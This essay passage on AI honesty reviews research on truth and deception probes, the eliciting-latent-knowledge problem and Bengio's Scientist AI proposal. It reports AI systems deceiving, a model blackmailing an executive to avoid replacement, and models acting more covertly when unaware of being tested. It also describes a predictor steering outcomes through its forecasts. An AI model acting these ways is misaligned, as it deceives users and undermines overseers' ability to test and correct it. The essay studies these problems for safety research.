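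A model can evidently retain the right answer while giving the wrong one. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements incorrectly, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97 to 10 per cent. Whatever the instructions, a probe could predict from the model's activations whether it was about to answer "true" or "false", and Long and colleagues infer that the facts survive inside the model. The probe is weak evidence of that, since it may detect only what the model is about to say. The model's errors are better evidence, because it could not get 90 per cent of true-or-false questions wrong without knowing most of the answers.

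### One probe doesn't catch every lie

Truth probes score statements, but researchers have also trained probes to detect when a model is being deceptive, using examples of honest and deceptive behaviour. Natarajan and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements under two instructions, to pretend to be honest and to pretend to be deceptive, and trained a probe to identify the instruction from the model's activations. They left out the last few words of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the full statement was true.

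They scored such probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random deceptive answer a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across ten datasets, a probe trained with the standard pair of instructions averaged 0.69. They then wrote many other pairs, some describing particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or giving in to pressure. The best single probe averaged 0.72, and using the best-matched probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.80.

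The standard probe did worst on a part of MASK, where its AUC was 0.37, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on dishonesty under pressure reached 0.70 on the same examples. The average of 0.80 is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. In practice, someone would have to know beforehand which kind of lie to look for. The researchers' tests on artificial data suggest that matching the probe to the kind of lie does help when that is known.

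A probe seems able to find the information it needs if it is trained on the right examples. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. But training on one kind of deception does not carry over to another. Earlier probes of this type also raised false alarms about harmless fiction and role-play, perhaps because they had learned to separate stating facts from making things up.

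Most training examples come from models that researchers have told to lie, which is the easiest kind of deception to produce in bulk. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared this with lies that Llama 3.1 70B told without instructions, in scenarios that gave it a reason to lie. For each kind, Luikham found the direction in which the activations differ between deceptive and honest answers. The two directions overlapped only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, where 1 would mean they were the same and about 0 would mean they had nothing in common.

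In Luikham's tests, a probe trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones with 98 per cent accuracy. A probe trained on instructed lies detected spontaneous ones with 89 per cent accuracy at best. When it also had to classify the type of deception, it correctly labelled only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions, but nearly all the honest answers. Developers who test a probe on models instructed to lie could therefore be much too confident that it will catch the lies users encounter. These results are for one model, and another AI model was used to identify which spontaneous answers were lies.

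If lies are rare, most of a probe's alarms will be false, as with people's judgements of who is lying. If one answer in a hundred is deceptive and the probe correctly classifies 89 per cent of both lies and honest answers, only about 8 per cent of its alarms will be real. Mahadik and Skapars say that developers mostly use a probe that needs few resources to decide which answers to pass on to a more resource-intensive check, which is a sensible use for a detector with that many false alarms.

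Mahadik and Skapars also tried to make probes work better on new datasets. They recorded a small model's activations while it played characters such as a spin doctor or a whistleblower, and found the main directions in which the activations for deceptive characters differed from those for honest ones. Probes restricted to three of these directions usually worked better on new datasets than probes that could use all the activations, but sometimes worse on the dataset they were trained on. This fits the idea that models group sources into personas, though the models tested were very small by current standards.

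### Motives that don't behave like motives

If a person's motive for hiding a tip is money, she will stop hiding it when hiding it loses money. Shkolnikov tested this with Alpha by telling it that its objective was to maximise returns. When concealment protected the gains, the instruction raised Gemma's preference for concealing the tip by 12 percentage points, in one of the two question wordings. When concealment forfeited the gains, the instruction should have lowered that preference, but it still raised it by 3 points. Qwen showed the same pattern, with rises of 9 and 4 points. Perhaps mentioning returns led the models to play a character who conceals things whether or not it makes money. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory, because checks suggested that the models hadn't reliably taken in what concealment would cost.

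If results like this hold up, someone who reasons about a model as they would about a salesman will sometimes misjudge the direction of its bias. The benevolence and incentives in Oktar and colleagues' formula assume a speaker who chooses words for their consequences. A model may do that in response to one prompt and follow a pattern from its training text in response to the next. Shkolnikov similarly argues that in the Hugging Face incident described earlier, the task prompt supplied the goal and the surrounding software kept the models working towards it. On that account, the incident shows that the models were capable and hard to contain, not that they were malicious.

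Some ordinary inferences about sources still apply to AI systems, including that a source may answer differently when it thinks someone is checking. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a simulated company in which a model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that suspecting a test caused the difference, since the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

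In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the user. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that the model took fewer covert actions when it was aware of being tested and more when it was unaware. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

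A house seller who knows which questions the buyer can check will answer those truthfully, so the checked answers can make the seller look more honest than they are. Test results can mislead in the same way when a model recognises tests. Suppose that a model deceives in 1 per cent of its answers in conversations it classifies as tests and in 20 per cent of its answers elsewhere. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real conversations for tests, testers will measure a deception rate of 4.8 per cent, while the rate for users will be 18.1 per cent. If more realistic scenarios reduced the share of tests it recognised to 30 per cent, testers would measure a rate of 14.3 per cent.

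## Can an AI be trained to report what is true and not what someone would say?

Suppose again that 65 per cent of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The language model that best predicts their answers gives "yes" a probability of 0.65, and its average log loss is about 0.65. If it gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 0.99, its average loss would be about 3.0. Training a model to predict what people write therefore penalises it for giving the correct answer when most people are wrong. It also rewards the model for repeating lies, because in the town where every seller denies flooding, the best prediction of a seller's answer is always "no".

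Such a model might still know the right answer, because predicting people's mistakes can take more knowledge than making them, as Yudkowsky argued. In reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking to work out what a human would say, or does that thinking by predicting human reasoning. He suggested comparing the model's direct forecast of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the same story. If the predicted reasoning gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps that people take.

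A model that thinks mainly by copying people will seldom know much that they don't, but one that predicts what people will say by first working out the facts may know things that nobody would have told us. Christiano thought that a good enough predictor would have to do the latter, but that AI would transform the world well before models got that good, so whether those earlier models worked out the facts would remain an empirical question.

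### Two reporters with the same training score

If a model contains information that its answers leave out, someone has to find a way to extract it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the AI carries out the actions with the best-looking result.

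Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look perfect. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations, because otherwise it could not have predicted the footage from a camera that no longer showed the room.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label the right answers only in simple cases, so the developers train the reporter on those and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones. But two very different reporters would learn to give the same answers in the simple cases.

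The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and reports that.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | A person's label |
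|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera an old picture | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes", wrongly |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters have the same loss, and nobody knows which one training would produce. Adding cases like the third makes matters worse, because their labels are wrong. If people mislabel ten clips out of a thousand, the direct translator's answers differ from ten labels and the human simulator's from none, so training favours the simulator. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes someone who asks such a model for an important insight and is told that his outgroup causes all problems.

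More cameras might help in practice, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them while a powerful AI was searching for plans that would fool every camera. They looked for a training method that would work in every case they could think of, with one side proposing methods and the other trying to describe situations in which they would fail. They tried a series of richer datasets, then a series of penalties meant to favour honest answers, and found a way for each to fail. This standard is demanding, since a method that fails in an imagined case might still work on real networks.

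They hoped to see significant progress by the end of 2022. Since then, truth probes have shown that a model can represent the right answer internally without giving it, as in Joshi and colleagues' artificial arithmetic. But a probe is also a kind of reporter, and one trained on statements that people have labelled may learn what people believe rather than what is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) still describes the problem as not fully resolved.

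### Choosing whom to predict

In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed an approach that doesn't require solving this problem. They compare a language model to the predictor in the vault. Its "camera" is the whole procedure that produced its training text, in which things happen, people write about some of them online, and a program collects and filters the pages. A prompt is like the first part of the footage. The model infers what sort of world would have produced that text and predicts what comes next.

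On this view, a model asked about an unsolved problem predicts how a page containing the question would continue, and that continuation may well be nonsense. The remedy is to write a prompt whose continuation would probably come from a careful and capable author. The "Professor Smith" prompt described earlier did this on a small scale.

The answer can then be no better than what the predicted author would know and be willing to say. The most likely author of an unusually good answer may also be another AI system, perhaps one with harmful aims, and the model would then predict what that system would write. Hubinger and colleagues therefore preferred prompts that describe people doing the work without AI.

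### Separating claims from facts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has proposed changing the training data instead. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Its planned system, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the predictor returns 0.05.

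The first step, which LawZero calls contextualisation, is to rewrite the training text. The rewritten text states direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven mathematical results as facts. It presents everything else as a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example that although the Sun does not revolve around the Earth, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. If someone flooded the internet with pages saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would learn to say so too. A model trained on rewritten versions of those pages should learn mainly about the people who wrote the originals.

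The second step is to make the truth of each claim a latent variable. Whenever a record shows that someone asserted X, the training procedure has to evaluate "X is true" as part of the explanation. A separate model, the Explainer, can generate other explanations, such as the speaker's motives. The predictor estimates the probability of each of these statements, and training adjusts the estimates so that together they account for the records.

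The third step sets the target. If P₀ is the prior and *D* is the whole set of records, the predictor should give a statement *y* in a context *x* the probability

P₀(*y* | *x*, *D*)

The target is the Bayesian posterior, the belief that someone should hold after seeing all the records if they started from a prior that favours theories with short descriptions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) supports this choice mathematically by showing that the posterior concentrates on the true theory as observations accumulate, if the prior gave that theory some probability.

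Suppose the records include three people's claims about a basement and one moisture meter reading. The buyer's prior probability of flooding is still 30 per cent, the seller behaves as she did earlier, and nobody has conferred.

| Record | Probability of the record if the basement flooded | Probability if it stayed dry | Chance of flooding so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller, who wants the sale, says it never flooded | 0.42 | 0.90 | 17% |
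| A neighbour, who fears for the value of his own house, says the same | 0.60 | 0.90 | 12% |
| A former tenant with nothing at stake says the same | 0.30 | 0.90 | 4% |
| The meter gives a high reading | 0.60 | 0.04 | 40% |

The predictor treats only the reading as a fact. The reading raises the chance of flooding tenfold and the chance that the seller lied from 3 to 30 per cent. If the predictor had ignored motives and treated all three people like the tenant, it would put the chance of flooding at only 19 per cent.

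The statement "The basement has never flooded" now has a probability of 60 per cent, while "A second neighbour with the same worry will say that the basement has never flooded" has a probability of 78 per cent. An ordinary language model in effect answers the second kind of question, whichever kind the user meant to ask. Scientist AI is supposed to answer both and keep the answers separate.

The table shows how often people with each motive say "never flooded" when it isn't true. The predictor would have to learn these rates from other records, which is the hardest part.

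### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A predictor can also be accurate for the wrong reason. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose at the World Cup and then plays badly to make sure of it.

Bengio and colleagues describe a mathematical version. A marker moves one step left or right along a line, and the probability that it moves right is whatever the predictor announces, provided the announcement is between 1/4 and 3/4. The predictor could keep the marker near a target by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of the target and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. Rewarding accuracy can't prevent this kind of steering, because every announcement in that range is correct.

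Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it must not favour a predictor because of what its answers would cause. Formally, they consider every way of exchanging future outcomes that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and require training to treat a predictor and its exchanged version alike. In the example, one such exchange swaps left and right. A predictor unchanged by this swap can't pull the marker towards +10 from both sides, because it would have to pull it towards −10 in the same way. It could still hold the marker at zero, because the swap doesn't move zero. The amount of protection depends on how many such exchanges exist, which they don't analyse.

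The requirement rules out rewarding the model for what happens after it answers, and choosing between saved versions by how they performed after release. The results of one predictor's answers may enter the data for a later predictor, but only as ordinary records.

This restricts the developers as well as the software. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero is developing commercial products based on Scientist AI. If a company dropped versions whose forecasts its customers disliked, it would again be selecting predictors for the consequences of their forecasts.

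A published forecast can change the outcome, so the predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers. The training procedure handles this with hypothetical questions about how probable the event would be if the answer were *q*. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring the model evaluates such questions accurately remains an open problem.

A guardrail uses these forecasts to decide whether to release an answer. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the probability at 55 per cent. Before releasing that figure, the surrounding software queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer being released. If answering adds too much risk, the software returns "noprediction". The surrounding software is allowed to act on consequences because people have written down its rules and can audit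 them.

### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues also want to know whether training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its answers would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss, and prove that at every step of training

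probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's starting values are random, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines, because it only averages over the bands. Formally it needs just one condition, that *C* is finite. For the result to offer much reassurance, several other things also have to be true:

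- Dangerous predictors are rare in every band, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors.
- Training doesn't happen to favour the dangerous ones. Consequence invariance removes any direct reason for it to do so, but accidental correlations could remain.
- The training loss reaches its minimum only at the Bayesian posterior.
- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data in order to steer the result.
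- The posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail, even though many answers that each add an acceptable risk could add up to an unacceptable one.
- The designers have specified the right harm, and giving no answer is a safe alternative.

The case for rarity seems the weakest. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor monitoring a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm results only if the predictor misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single network's errors are likely to have common causes, just as the nine AI judges described earlier were worth only about two independent ones. If one predictor in a thousand tended to underrate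 this kind of harm, it could make all 10,000 errors for that reason, and *R* would be about one in a thousand.

Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would show that *R* is large, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's own estimate, so it gives no protection against a hazard that the data contain too little information to recognise. It also doesn't cover misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

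Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt the claim about *C*. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe, the predictor will eventually be safe too. This argument does not cover the imperfect predictors that developers would have in the meantime.

### Experiments so far

The paper with the theorem reports no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say that they are testing each component at increasing scale. In November 2026, Be Giant described the system as still being built.

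One idea behind this approach is that truth explains a mixed body of text more simply than error does, and there is some evidence on this. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would have given the correct solution half of the probability and spread the other half over all the possible errors. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent. Comparing the correct solution with only one possible error would have given 77.6 per cent and made the preference look much stronger than it was.

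The models therefore leaned towards the truth without anyone labelling it, but only slightly. These errors were also random, whereas a set of lies that all follow from one false story might be nearly as simple as the truth.

### Who decides what counts as verified?

LawZero hasn't published a finished method for rewriting the data. Its rule is to treat a record as a claim unless it is a measurement, the output of a program or a proof, but its examples don't always fit this rule. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, but say elsewhere that published scientific theories should be treated as claims, so that the predictor doesn't have to accept the current consensus.

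Even a measurement usually enters the data because somebody wrote it down. In the basement example, a surveyor presumably read the meter and typed the number into a report. Suppose one report in ten is wrong, and a wrong one is as likely to give a high reading as a low one. The chance of flooding then falls from 40 to 23 per cent. A predictor that treats the reading as fact can't make this correction. Bengio and colleagues expect errors in the rewriting to be rare, and propose checks on data quality and more caution where the data are doubtful. That may be enough for accidental errors, but someone who wanted to mislead the system would try to get a false statement classified as a measurement.

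Some sentences, such as "Red is the best colour", are neither true nor false, and philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be. Bengio and colleagues argue that the rewriting avoids this dispute, because everyone agrees that there is a fact about whether a particular person said that torture is wrong. They add that even if there are moral truths, nothing guarantees that the predictor will find them.

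### Can a few facts reveal which claims are true?

In the mirror-image problem, the same neighbours had answered every question, so inspecting a few basements was enough to show whether most of the neighbours were right. A few verified facts can likewise show whether many other claims are true, if the same sources made those claims with the same motives.

In other cases, no number of facts about floods would show whether a seller is lying or ignorant, because both kinds of seller give the same answers equally often. The posterior would rightly remain divided between them. Bengio and colleagues accept that people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs are unobservable and that the predictor can only estimate their probability. A source's hidden state will therefore never be among the verified facts.

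The predictor might also learn the wrong meaning of "true", so that internally "X is true" stands for "experts accept X". If experts are right about 95 per cent of the things that instruments can check, about five in every hundred verified measurements will contradict them, and those five distinguish the two meanings. If the people who prepare the data include only measurements that experts agree with, the data will contain no such cases. The predictor would then be in the same position as the reporter in the vault, which learned only from cases that people already understood.

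Scientist AI does have an advantage over that reporter. An instrument can record something that nobody believed, and a person's mistaken label would enter the data only as a claim. Scientist AI would treat the camera's picture as a measurement of what the camera showed, and "The diamond is in the vault" would remain a latent variable.

### From checkable claims to uncheckable ones

Users will mostly want answers to questions that measurement can't settle. Verified facts are scarce for such questions, so the predictor has to extend the meaning of "true" from mathematics and measurement to subjects such as history and politics.

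Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that an AI will learn to report what is true. Training requires evaluating whether each claim someone makes is true, so the predictor gets practice in every subject. The same words also appear in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and a distorted meaning would be hard to fit to all of them. They also argue that facts should be the better explanation of what people say, because people's beliefs generally have causes in the world and a single fact can explain many people's statements.

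That argument is strongest on subjects where people find out when they are wrong. Astronomers before Copernicus wrote that the Sun went round the Earth largely because their teachers and books said so, and "the authorities accept X" would have explained their writings better than "X is true". On such subjects, training might reward the predictor for learning what people believe. Bengio and colleagues treat their argument as an assumption to test, for instance by asking the same question in both syntaxes or checking that a translated question gets the same answer. A predictor that had learned "experts accept X" would pass many of these tests, because experts seldom judge a claim differently once it is translated. The most informative tests would use questions that most sources got wrong, where a later measurement kept out of the training data revealed the error.

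The predictor might also know something and still give a false answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that its reasoning has to pass through explicit statements, each with a probability that affects the final answer, so a misleading explanation should produce inconsistencies that training penalises. They concede that knowledge the model can't put into words could escape this check. They offer the theorem as a guarantee instead, since it is supposed to make harmful combinations of such errors unlikely without anyone having to read the model's knowledge directly.

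### What it would cost

Bengio and colleagues intend to train the predictor from scratch because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people. Someone would have to rewrite an enormous amount of text and attach a source and date to each claim. Training would need latent statements as well as the text. At run time, the system may average over several sets of explanations before it answers. The guardrail also needs two further estimates of harm.

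They argue that the rewritten data lose no information, so a predictor with the same architecture, data and computing power as an ordinary language model should in principle retain its abilities, but they haven't verified this. They suggest that fine-tuning an existing model on rewritten data could provide early evidence about accuracy and safety, though such a model would not meet the conditions of their argument.

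The ban on learning from consequences may be a bigger drawback than the computing required. Companies improve AI agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and the predictor can't learn that way. Bengio and colleagues reply that other software can search databases, run programs and take actions, while the predictor only estimates probabilities. They leave the design of such agents to later work. A predictor could be useful without matching the best agents, because a guardrail has to judge proposed actions, not invent them. But it would need to understand those actions well enough to foresee the harm, and a more capable agent may propose actions whose effects are harder to predict.
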